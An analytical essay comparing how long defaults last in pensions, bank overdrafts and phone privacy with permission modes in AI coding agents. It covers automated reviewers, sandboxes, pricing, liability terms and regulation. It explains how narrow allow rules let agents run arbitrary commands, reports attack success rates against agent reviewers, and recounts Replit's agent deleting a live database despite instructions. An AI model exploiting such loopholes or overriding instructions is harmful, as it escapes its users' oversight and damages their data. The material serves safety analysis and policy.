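Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results on nudges, including defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, correcting for unpublished null results, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, as defaults do, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range for that group ran from zero to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided.

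Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero average to an assumption that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the observed results were positive. A symmetrical curve centred near zero fits them only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. But the published results would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired, so those results alone can't show which explanation is right.

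Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own check for missing studies and found signs that studies with larger effects were missing. Including them would raise the average, but such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. So the evidence for defaults is better than for most nudges, but 27 points is a poor forecast of a default's effect in any particular product.

The effect can also shrink with time, even for workplace pensions, the most famous success of defaults. White cites an early study in which 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared people hired in the year before and the year after nine American firms introduced automatic pension policies. Extrapolating from the early research would have put the gain in saving at 2.6% of income, but the paper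 found 0.6%.

One reason was that many employees who had to sign up eventually did so. Others left their jobs and took the money out. Some firms also raised contributions every year unless the employee declined. In a larger sample of 21 pension plans with this feature, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher and steadier, at about 60%, among customers of the pension manager Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample noticed each increase more.

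### Willis's slippery defaults

The law professor Lauren Willis studied a default that failed much faster. Since 2010, US banks have needed customers' consent before charging them for overdrawing at a cash machine or with a one-off card payment. The median overdraft on a debit card had been about $20, and the median fee $27. Regulators cited the pension research and expected most customers to keep the default, under which the bank declines the payment and charges no fee.

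Willis (2013) found in *When Nudges Fail* that the people the rule was meant to protect were the most likely to leave its default. At a group of large banks, 15% of all accounts had left the default by the end of 2010, compared with 45% of accounts with more than ten overdrafts in half a year. At the banks with the highest rates of leaving, 66% of these frequently overdrawn accounts left.

US customers paid an estimated $20 billion in overdraft fees in 2009, and the banks worked hard to keep that income. They stationed staff at cash machines, called people who often overdrew, and showed online banking customers a screen they had to answer before continuing. In one survey, almost half of the customers who had left the default said they did so partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed.

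Willis concluded that a protective default is likely to fail when a firm has a strong motive to oppose it and can reach customers as they decide, and when those customers find the choice confusing and have no settled preference. No such firm opposed the pension enrolment default. Confusion alone tends to keep people with the default, but it also makes them easier to steer. Sunstein (2016) adds in *Nudges That Fail* that defaults also fail for people who already know what they want.

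### How users left the approval prompt

Claude Code originally asked before most actions by default. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two percent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These groups overlap, so the figures can't be added, and some departures from the default were minor. A user who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts towards the 62%, even if she approved everything else by hand. The bypass figure counts sessions, so a developer who starts ten sessions a day has ten times the weight of one who starts one.

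Other people stay in Manual mode, the default, but approve requests without reading them, so the number of people in that mode overstates how many are deciding what their agents may do. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, approving unread requests was more common among developers who gave their agents more autonomy.

Willis's theory explains only part of this. No one called Claude Code users to persuade them to turn off the prompts, but the prompts interrupted them all day. That gave them a motive similar to that of the many bank customers who gave in to end an annoyance. A default can evidently fail even without a hostile firm if keeping it is annoying enough.

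A defender of the theory could reply that Anthropic was the interested firm, since it gains when people use agents more and its prompts included options to stop them from appearing. That may explain many of the "don't ask again" clicks. It explains bypass mode less well, because one of the flags that turn it on is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions", so users who typed it were ignoring Anthropic's advice. Sunstein's point about strong preferences explains their choice better.

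Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of sessions in Amazon's Kiro started with all tools trusted, about half the rate at which Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. This difference doesn't show that Kiro had the better default, because the Kiro figure comes from a single week and Kiro's users may do different work from Claude Code's.

OpenCode, another coding agent, has a much less restrictive default than Claude Code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that this default allows nearly everything inside the project folder. OpenCode asks for approval when the agent tries to leave the folder or open a file that often holds passwords, and when the agent gets stuck in a loop. It has no sandbox enforced by the operating system. Users may well keep this default, but only because it already gives them the freedom that Claude Code's users left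 their default to get, so a high retention rate wouldn't mean the default is safe.

### Rules that look narrow

Many of the rules Claude Code users wrote gave the agent far more freedom than their wording suggests. For example, a rule that allows any Python command restricts only the first word of the command. Python can run a whole program typed on the same line, and that program can start a second shell that accepts any command. Rules for Node, which runs JavaScript, have the same flaw.

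Two narrow permissions can also combine into a broad one. Suppose a developer allows an agent to run only one command, "npm test", which runs a project's tests. A file in the project folder determines what that command does, so if the agent can also edit files there without asking, it can change "npm test" to run any command.

Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node. It didn't say clearly whether these are percentages of all users or of the 49.5% who had written a rule. If they cover all users, almost everyone with a rule had in effect switched off the prompt for shell commands. If they cover only the rule-writers, about 24% of all users had.

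Better tools can prevent some of this. When an OpenCode user chooses "always allow", the software looks the command up in a list of about 130 entries to decide how many of its words to remember. Approving one commit this way lets the agent make more commits, but doesn't approve all git commands. This wouldn't help with the rewritten test, because the command's wording stays the same.

### Who moved in August 2026

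In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview for Team customers. It made auto mode the Claude Code default on its main subscription plans in August, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. The August change affected people differently depending on what they had done before:

| Before the change | If the user does nothing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| She never set a default and approves commands herself | New sessions start in auto mode | A model makes most of her decisions |
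| She never set a default but allows any Python command | New sessions start in auto mode, which ignores that rule | The reviewer checks commands that used to run unchecked |
| She starts in bypass mode with a flag or a saved setting | She stays in bypass mode, perhaps after a one-time offer to switch | None |

The change therefore mainly moved people who were still, at least nominally, using the old default. People in bypass mode had the most to gain from a reviewer, but they had already chosen a different setting, so a new default could at most offer them the option to switch.

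Users with broad allow rules probably gained the most protection. However, Claude Code only suspends these rules rather than deleting them. If one of these users goes back to Manual mode to be more careful, her old rules, such as one allowing Python, apply again, and she will see fewer prompts than she expects.

The new default should be less burdensome for users than the old one. At the payroll company Gusto, the reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions, and when that happens Claude can often find another way to proceed without involving the user. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's work. Amazon charges for the actions that Kiro's reviewer checks, so Kiro users who want fewer prompts pay more if they choose the safer way to reduce them.

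Anthropic's announcement and October update include no figures on how many people stayed in auto mode, or how many switched to Manual or bypass mode. Anthropic staff told Willison in July that almost everyone at the company used auto mode, but this is a poor guide to what customers will do because the company makes auto mode and has made it the default for staff. Anthropic's comparison of harm in flagged sessions may not hold for people who are in auto mode by default, since they may be less experienced or do different work. Those sessions took place in May and June, when most people in auto mode had presumably chosen it.

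### Defaults on phones and in the cloud

Apple also changed an access default on the iPhone in April 2021. Before then, an app could use the phone's advertising identifier to track its owner across other companies' apps unless the owner turned this off in settings, which only a minority did. Since then, each app has had to ask permission. Analytics firms' estimates of how many people agree vary, but most are below half. Advertisers had as much reason as the banks to persuade people to switch back, but Apple shows the prompt only once per app and forbids apps from withholding features from people who refuse or rewarding people who agree.

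Apple also made people choose, so this wasn't purely a change of default. Microsoft had tried a simpler change in 2012, when it announced that its next browser would send websites a "do not track" signal unless the user turned it off. Willis recounts that companies that track web users promptly said they would ignore the signal. Users could keep that default for years and get no protection, whereas an iPhone withholds the identifier from an app if the user refuses.

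Since Android 11, released in 2020, Android has automatically withdrawn sensitive permissions that users had granted to apps they haven't opened for a few months. Google later extended this to older versions. Loss aversion shouldn't matter much here, because users lose nothing they are using. The share of withdrawn permissions that users later restore would be a useful measure of overgranting, since a low share would suggest that most were no longer needed.

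Cloud providers often apply new defaults only to new customers or new resources. In April 2023, Amazon began to block public access by default to newly created storage buckets, which hold customers' files. Datadog found that the share of buckets with this block rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024, though some customers had turned it on themselves. The share of buckets open to the public stayed at about 1.5%, perhaps because existing buckets kept their old settings.

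Google made a similar change for new organisations in May 2024. It stopped automatically giving the default account used by virtual machines the power to edit almost everything in a project. Later that year, Datadog found that 33% of virtual machines on Google's cloud had sensitive permissions through a default account. We would expect roughly that if most of the machines belonged to older customers, but we can't measure the effect of the change without a comparable figure from before it.

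Microsoft changed the default for existing customers as well. Since July 2025, employees at companies using the consent policy that Microsoft manages have needed an administrator's approval to give an outside app access to company files. Companies that had set their own policy kept it. A default like this could have stopped a grant like the Vercel employee's, unless an administrator had approved it. The person who wants the app can't switch the default off, which should help it last. But requests now pile up with administrators, who may start approving them in bulk or restore the old policy. Determining whether the default held would require data on how often administrators did either.

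### What the lasting defaults have in common

| Default | What it costs to keep | Who encourages people to leave | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension enrolment | Lower take-home pay | Nobody | 86% of new employees joined in an early study, against 50% without it |
| No paid overdrafts | Declined payments and constant marketing | Banks, in person and online | 45% of heavy users at some large banks left within months |
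| iPhone apps must ask to track | One prompt per app | Advertisers and app makers, within Apple's rules | Most refused tracking, by most estimates |
| New Amazon storage is private | Nothing, unless the files are meant to be public | Nobody | Buckets with a block rose from 73% to 79% |
| Claude Code asks before most actions | Dozens of prompts a day or more | Anthropic, with options in the prompt | 62% had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" |

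The cases are few and measure different things, but how much a default annoys people seems to be the best predictor of whether they leave it. People tolerate a single prompt or a restriction they rarely notice, but they turn off a default that interrupts their work. More people leave when an opponent of the default has access to them and campaigns against it, as the banks did, though large numbers of Claude Code users left without such a campaign. Defaults should also last longer when users need someone else's approval to leave, as with Microsoft's consent policy, but no figures confirm this yet.

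On this reasoning, users should be more likely to stay with a sandbox than with a prompt for every command, unless their agents constantly need the internet. They should also be fairly likely to stay with auto mode, since it seldom interrupts them, but if it keeps blocking legitimate commands, they will have a reason to switch to bypass mode.

### What a staggered rollout could show

A simple comparison of Claude Code before and after August could not separate the effect of the new default from the effects of other changes. Anthropic's release notes for the week of the announcement, *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), list both the new default and a feature that lets sessions message one another. Users' skills and the models were also changing.

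Anthropic made auto mode the default for its main subscribers in August but kept it optional for enterprise customers at first, which allows a better comparison. Suppose the share of sessions starting in bypass mode fell from 25% to 17% among subscribers, and from 22% to 20% among enterprise users who still had the old default (invented figures). The estimated effect of the new default would be the difference between the two falls, or six percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which may not be true because enterprise administrators can lock their staff's settings.

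The platform could remove this problem by choosing at random which accounts get a new default first. It could then check after one week, one month and three months how many people in each group were still using the automated reviewer, and which mode the others had switched to. If most people who leave the reviewer switch to Manual, they are taking decisions back from the model, but if most switch to bypass mode, the default is losing the users it was meant to protect. The platform would also need to keep the late group on the old default long enough to see how many turn the reviewer on themselves, because Choi and colleagues found that this kind of catching up removed much of the apparent benefit of pension defaults.

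Harm is harder to measure because it is rare. If one session in 10,000 caused serious unrequested damage (again an invented figure), a platform would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to detect a halving of that rate with the usual 80% statistical power. It would need more sessions if many came from the same users. It would also have to grade a random sample of all sessions, not just the flagged ones.

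Amazon could still run this experiment, because Kiro's reviewer was off by default when it launched in November. It could turn the reviewer on for one random group of paying users and make it free for another, who would have to turn it on themselves. A third group would get it both free and switched on, and everyone else would keep the current default and price. Comparing the four groups would show how much the reviewer's use depends on the default and how much on the price.

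## Do platforms profit from safe defaults?

Amazon would have to give up some revenue to run that experiment, because it charges for Kiro's reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI don't charge their subscribers for theirs. Whether a safe default lasts probably depends partly on whether it makes money for the company that sets it, and people disagree about whether it does.

Some argue that platforms profit from broad access. An agent that can open every account looks more capable than one that keeps asking for permission. It also works for longer, which earns the platform more if customers pay by use. Someone who has connected her mail, calendar and files to one agent and written dozens of rules for it won't want to start again with a rival.

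Others argue that safety is profitable because breaches damage a company's reputation, business customers reject products their security teams distrust, and people who suffer losses sue.

A reviewer that replaces prompts is weak evidence for either claim. It is safer than bypass mode, but it also lets the agent run for longer, so a company with either motive might offer one. A sandbox that blocks the internet is a better test, because it protects users but stops the agent from doing some work.

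### Who pays for the reviewer

Platforms can earn a lot of money from long agent runs. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* sets prices on credit-based plans by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Codex pricing*, Migdal describes a trial in which his company bought a business plan and allowed $270 of extra usage. One typical code change used the full $270 within 24 hours, with up to seven helper agents working at once.

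On a fixed subscription, a longer run uses more of the platform's computing power but brings in no extra revenue unless the customer reaches her limit and upgrades. The platform therefore has less reason to lengthen runs for subscribers than for customers who pay by use.

Yet Anthropic made its reviewer free for subscribers first, on 7 August, the day it announced that auto mode would become the default. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the charge for customers who paid by use ended on 19 September, when Anthropic's servers took over the reviewing by default. Anthropic still counts the checks as paid usage when the customer's copy of Claude Code sends them separately.

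OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* describes the Codex reviewer's checks as free and outside the plan's usage limits for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account. Amazon offers Kiro's reviewer only to paying customers. That reviewer runs on an Anthropic model, so Amazon presumably pays Anthropic for each check, which may be why it passes the charge on to customers.

Anthropic advertised auto mode both as safer than manual approval and as a way to leave its models running for hours on large tasks. Making the review free is consistent with both claims. Charging for it would also have been awkward, because people hadn't turned the feature on themselves.

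The sandboxes are more informative. OpenAI turns Codex's sandbox on by default, even though it has complained about the lost productivity. That supports the claim that safety is profitable, or at least that OpenAI thinks it is. Claude Code's sandbox also costs nothing extra, but Anthropic leaves it off by default, so the obstacle there seems to be friction rather than price.

### What a small charge does to a heavy user

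Kiro's *Pricing* lists plans from $20 a month for 1,000 credits to $200 for 10,000, with extra credits at $0.04 each. A task uses at least 0.01 credits. Amazon's announcement of the reviewer didn't include a price per check, so the example below uses two possible prices.

Suppose a heavy user has an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, 250 days a year. In Amazon's internal trial, about 30% of actions went to the reviewer. At that rate, her agent would need 75,000 checks a year. She has used up her monthly credits, so she pays for each check. Without the reviewer, she would use bypass mode.

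In an invented example, the yearly chance of serious harm is 4% in bypass mode and 0.5% with the reviewer. The harm costs $20,000, of which the user bears 5%, or $1,000. The reviewer saves the user an average of $35 a year (3.5% of $1,000) and saves everyone, including the user, a total of $700 (3.5% of $20,000).

| Charge per check | Her yearly bill | Her expected saving | Everyone's expected saving | Cheaper choice for her |
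|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $35 | $700 | Reviewer |
| 0.01 credits | $30 | $35 | $700 | Reviewer, just |
| 0.05 credits | $150 | $35 | $700 | Bypass mode |

A fifth of a cent per check is enough to make bypass mode cheaper for the user, even though the reviewer's total benefit to everyone is still well above its price. This is the same problem as in the user's incentive model, but here the platform adds to the cost of the safer choice.

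The charge for checks matters less to light users. Unused monthly credits expire, so the checks cost nothing extra for users who never run out. The charge most affects people whose agents do the most, and those agents also have the most chances to cause harm.

The heavy user might not want the reviewer even if it were free. In Amazon's trial, the reviewer passed about 2% of its checks to the user. At that rate, the heavy user would get six prompts a day. Answering them at ten seconds each would take about four hours a year, and she may value that time at more than $35.

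### Paying to control other people's agents

The makers of the three coding agents give individuals most of the basic protection at no extra charge. Businesses also want to limit what their staff's agents can do, and to see what those agents did.

| Product | Reviewer | Sandbox | What an employer can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Free with a ChatGPT login, off until selected | On by default | Requirements that override staff's own settings, and access by role |
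| Claude Code | Free and on by default for subscribers | No extra charge, off by default | A starting mode for all staff, and a ban on bypass mode or auto mode |
| Kiro | Paid plans only, charged by use, off by default | Optional on the user's computer, on in the paid web version | Rules that block actions or force a prompt |

Employers' powers differ by platform. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an employer can set a starting mode, but staff can still switch to any other mode the employer hasn't disabled. According to Kiro, an administrator's rules can restrict staff's access but not expand it, and a file with a formatting mistake makes Kiro refuse every action until someone fixes it.

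Detailed logs tend to come with the larger business plans. OpenAI lists its Compliance API, which records Codex use even on employees' own computers, among its enterprise controls. Anthropic introduced audit logs with its Enterprise plan in 2024. Kiro offers teams usage analytics, though these may not record each command. A small company on a cheaper plan may therefore be able to restrict an agent but have few records of what it did if something goes wrong.

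Microsoft used to sell security logs in this way. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. State Department staff detected the intrusion with a log that Microsoft reserved for customers on its more expensive licences. After criticism from the US government, Microsoft agreed within weeks to give many more customers these logs at no extra charge. It also doubled the standard period for keeping records to 180 days.

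The case supports both claims. Microsoft earned money by selling a safety feature separately, and it gave that up only after a breach, when its reputation and an important customer were at stake.

Makers of agents have also acted after public failures. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Vercel changed its default for environment variables after it was breached. Concern for reputation can evidently lead companies to adopt safer defaults, but these companies acted only after a visible failure, and excessive access that nobody has abused yet doesn't put the same pressure on them.

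Many software companies also charge extra for single sign-on, which lets employees use one work account for every service and lets the employer cut off someone who leaves everywhere at once. Critics call this the "SSO tax". Sellers have a commercial reason for it. Large companies insist on single sign-on and can afford to pay more, so sellers can use the feature to identify them. Small companies that can't afford it go without. Kiro is an exception and offers single sign-on to teams on plans that start at $20 per user.

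### Who bears the loss under the contracts

Platforms would have a strong reason to choose safe defaults if they had to pay for the damage their agents did, but they try to avoid that liability through their contracts. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all actions Claude takes for them and use the service at their own risk. Anthropic also tells them not to rely on any action "without independently confirming" it, yet it sells auto mode as a way to stop checking every action.

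OpenAI added a section on agents to its *Service terms* (2026) in the autumn, according to the change log in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*. In it, OpenAI notes that users decide how much access and authority to give an agent, and makes them responsible for what the agent does, including purchases. Users must also supervise the agent in a way "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This requirement is more realistic than Anthropic's wording, but users can't easily tell beforehand how much supervision would satisfy it.

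Both approaches are common. Loyal Agents reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four shifted the risk to users, whether or not they paid. All four companies also cap what a user can recover. The table's figures for Google and xAI come from Loyal Agents, and ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI's clause.

| Company | Most a consumer can recover | For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year |
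|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
| OpenAI | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Google | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| xAI | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater | $100 to $240, depending on which fees count |

Where such a cap holds, a user who loses $20,000 could recover about $200. Anthropic acknowledges in its terms that some places don't allow all of these limits.

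A liability cap binds the customer who agreed to it, but the people whose messages were in her mailbox could still try to sue the platform. Anthropic's terms deal with this through an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover Anthropic's losses from her use of the service, including the agent's actions. This increases the user's share of the loss, but it probably weakens Anthropic's incentive to be careful more than it strengthens hers, because few users will have read the clause and few could pay for a large breach.

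The first time someone starts Claude Code in bypass mode, she is asked in a dialog to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If she accepts, she isn't asked again in later sessions. The consumer terms already made her responsible for every action, including those the reviewer approves, so the dialog seems more useful as a warning than as a transfer of risk. For the same reason, choosing the safer mode doesn't give her better legal protection.

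OpenAI's copyright terms offer that kind of reward. OpenAI promises to cover API and business customers if they are sued for copyright infringement over the model's output, unless they disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature. A platform could similarly cover some losses caused by agents, as long as the user had kept the sandbox and reviewer on. That would give the platform a financial reason to make both work well and users a financial reason to leave them on. Large customers may be able to negotiate something like this, since Reworked reports that providers concede far less in most enterprise AI contracts than they reasonably could.

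No court appears to have ruled on one of these clauses after an agent misused access that its user had granted. In the closest case, from Canada in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling suggests that a business is liable to its customers for the AI it deploys, but it doesn't settle whether the business can recover the money from the company that built the AI.

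### What insurers will cover

A business that can't recover its loss from a platform may turn to its insurer. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI-related losses by default, which lawyers call "silent" coverage. Insurers have begun to limit this coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to Fenwick.

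Insurers can choose among three versions of the exclusion. Insurance Journal (2026) explains that the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes some privacy claims. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use of AI, and even to a company's AI policies and procedures. A director sued for approving an agent without proper limits might therefore have no cover.

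The ISO exclusions probably matter less for overgranting than they first appear. An agent with too much access is more likely to leak data or lose money than to injure someone. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that policies for cyber attacks and technology errors may still cover some AI losses, including privacy claims and business interruption. Most AI lawsuits so far have also been about other things, such as copyright, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders.

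As of July, nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the exclusions, and no major case had tested them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, but that some might instead charge a higher premium to cover AI.

If an insurer excludes losses caused by agents, the business bears them, which gives it a reason to be careful but no guidance on how. An insurer that covers agents can ask about their settings first, much as cyber insurers often insist on multi-factor login. It could charge less if the business bans bypass mode and keeps customer data out of the agents' reach. But there is little claims history to show how much those measures reduce losses, so the discount would be hard to set properly.

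### What buyers can compare

Businesses can also push for safety when they choose a product. In August, Anthropic published results from the Trajectory Labs test comparing Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. No attack got past Claude in auto mode. With Codex's reviewer on, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have put Claude at a disadvantage. But the test left out Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions and any safeguards in them, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer the week before Anthropic published the results. A company that commissions a test can also decide not to publish unfavorable results.

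Most of the gap between the products came from the models, since nearly all the attacks on Claude failed even in bypass mode. Attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19.03% of the time with no reviewer and full access, and less than a third as often with the reviewer. The test also didn't compare the companies' default settings, because Codex users have to select the reviewer themselves.

Large buyers don't have to accept the default. Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were turning off permission checks altogether, and Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. The platforms also treat business customers more cautiously. Anthropic delayed its new default for enterprise customers so administrators could review it. OpenAI leaves Codex's cloud tasks off for enterprise customers until an administrator enables them.

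This pressure works best on things a buyer can see and change, such as whether a sandbox is on or whether staff can select bypass mode. It may not help other users, because a platform can satisfy a bank by giving its administrators a switch and still leave the default unchanged for a freelancer who has never heard of it.

The quality of a reviewer is much harder to judge. Anthropic has published the share of dangerous commands its reviewer blocks, while OpenAI has emphasised how rarely its reviewer needs a person. Amazon gave the share of actions that Kiro's reviewer approves, blocks or refers to the user, but not how many harmful ones it misses. These figures measure different things, so a buyer can't use them to rank the three reviewers. Even basic facts about a reviewer can be unclear to customers. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review*, a customer who had noticed heavy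 use of OpenAI's reviewer asked what it did, whether it counted against paid usage and how to turn it off.

The economist George Akerlof described this general problem in 1970, using used cars as his example. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers have less reason to offer it. A reviewer that misses 5% of harmful actions probably costs more to develop and run than one that misses 20%, but customers can't tell them apart until something goes wrong. An independent laboratory could help by testing every product with its default settings and publishing how many harmful actions it missed and how many harmless ones it blocked.

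Buyers can at least compare prices. Two large rivals offer free review, so Amazon should come under pressure to drop Kiro's charge for it. If Amazon keeps the charge and its customers stay, the reviewer probably matters little to them when they choose a coding agent.

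## What could regulation of defaults do?

If buyers can't tell how well an agent's default settings protect them, a government could set a minimum level of protection for every product. EU and UK law already has several rules about default settings and human control, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for websites, routers and software that makes decisions about people, and they only partly cover agents.

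### What existing law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 25(2), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, requires a data controller to process by default "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The duty covers how much data it collects, how far it processes them, how long it keeps them and who can access them.

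This rule applies to an agent's scopes. If a calendar assistant requests the whole mailbox by default, its maker should have to explain why a summary of next week's appointments needs it. The maker can't defend the default by saying that users could change it, because the EU guidelines described on dataprotection.ro also count settings that users control as defaults. PANELFIT's *Analysis of Data Protection by Default in Art. 25(2) GDPR* gives the example of a social network's setting for who can see a post. Ireland's data protection authority enforced the rule in a similar case in 2023, when it fined TikTok €345 million, partly for making children's accounts public by default.

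The weak point is the word "purpose", because the maker of a general assistant can describe its purpose as helping with whatever the user asks, and then almost any data might be necessary. The article also does little about approval settings. It requires a person to intervene before personal data become available to an unlimited number of people, so a default that let an agent publish someone's travel plans without asking might break it. But the article doesn't cover an agent that deletes a database of spare parts, because no personal data are involved.

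When a company gives an agent to its staff, the company is usually the controller, but it may have little say in how the product works. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), the law professor Lee Bygrave predicted that Article 25 would have limited influence on how developers build systems, partly because it gave them too little incentive.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on manufacturers instead. According to the text in Prighter's *Annex I*, manufacturers must sell products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. The main duties start on 11 December 2027. They probably cover an agent that people install on a computer, including its sandbox and approval settings, but an agent that runs entirely on a website may fall outside the act.

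Even for installed agents, the act leaves open what "secure" means. By default, Codex uses a sandbox and Claude Code uses an automated reviewer, and each maker could argue that its choice is appropriate to the risk. The act also requires protection against unauthorised access, but that doesn't help much when the user has given the agent too much access.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it won't cover most mail assistants and coding agents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

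The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to monitor the system, override it and bring it to a safe halt, but it doesn't require a prompt before every action. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Only certain systems that identify people from a distance need two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

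The UK's ban on default passwords took effect on 29 April 2024, the date set in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023). Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user. IoT Security Foundation's *UK PSTI Executive Brief* (2024) puts the maximum penalty at £10 million. A smart speaker with a built-in agent must meet the password rule, but its maker can still give the agent access to all of a household's messages.

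| Law | Main duties start | An agent's scopes | Its approval settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25(2) | May 2018 | Covered where they give access to personal data | Mostly not covered, except perhaps for publishing |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 | Probably covered for installed agents | Probably covered for installed agents |
| AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not directly covered | Covered for high-risk systems, without requiring prompts |
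| UK password ban | April 2024 | Not covered | Not covered |

### Guidance and a pull the other way

Official guidance published in 2026 is much more specific about agents, and nearly all of it recommends least privilege, though most of it is voluntary. In May, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint guidance that called least privilege critical for agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The Dutch data protection authority had warned in February about highly autonomous agents with broad access, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

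It is harder to decide who should limit agents' access. In October, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published ten recommendations for users, titled *Cuidado con lo que le confías* ("Be careful what you entrust to it"). The AEPD advises users to grant read-only access to a single folder or calendar where they can, to avoid "always allow" unless they really need it, and to read what they approve. It warns that accepting every permission out of tiredness isn't control. This advice is sensible, but it is a long list of chores of the kind Herley thought users were right to ignore. Several of the tips apply only "when the service allows it", which was not the case for some of the agents that Michael and Roesner tested.

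According to the summary in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), the AEPD also expects providers to offer features including permissions that users can understand, an activity history, an immediate stop and "configurable confirmation for high-impact actions". A provider could satisfy that last item with a confirmation setting that is off by default.

The AEPD went further for organisations. Its February guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, adopts a "Rule of 2" that security engineers first used for browsers. Without further safeguards, an agent may do at most two of three things: process unchecked content, access sensitive information, and act automatically. An agent that reads incoming email, has free access to private files and sends replies by itself does all three, which the AEPD considers unacceptable. A company could withhold the files, accept only trusted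 messages or have a person supervise the replies, which is the easiest option to adopt but depends on that person paying attention.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on the technical means of limiting access. NIST wrote that tokens limited to a narrow task and a particular service are already available, although the standards still need to develop. It also warned that replacing old API keys with a modern authorisation system doesn't automatically narrow access. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened a consultation with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Brennan, Milner and colleagues' *Shaping the future of AI security*, developers could comment on how to apply least privilege to an agent whose behaviour they can't predict.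 NIST was still publishing design principles in October, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary framework for agents in January. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before they deploy it, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and to check whether that oversight works in practice.

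British regulators are closest to making guidance binding, at least where agents handle money. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four regulators, explained in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) that existing law applies to personal agents. Two weeks later, its letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these products may need FCA authorisation, and where they do, the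 power to refuse it gives the regulator far more influence over their defaults than publishing advice would.

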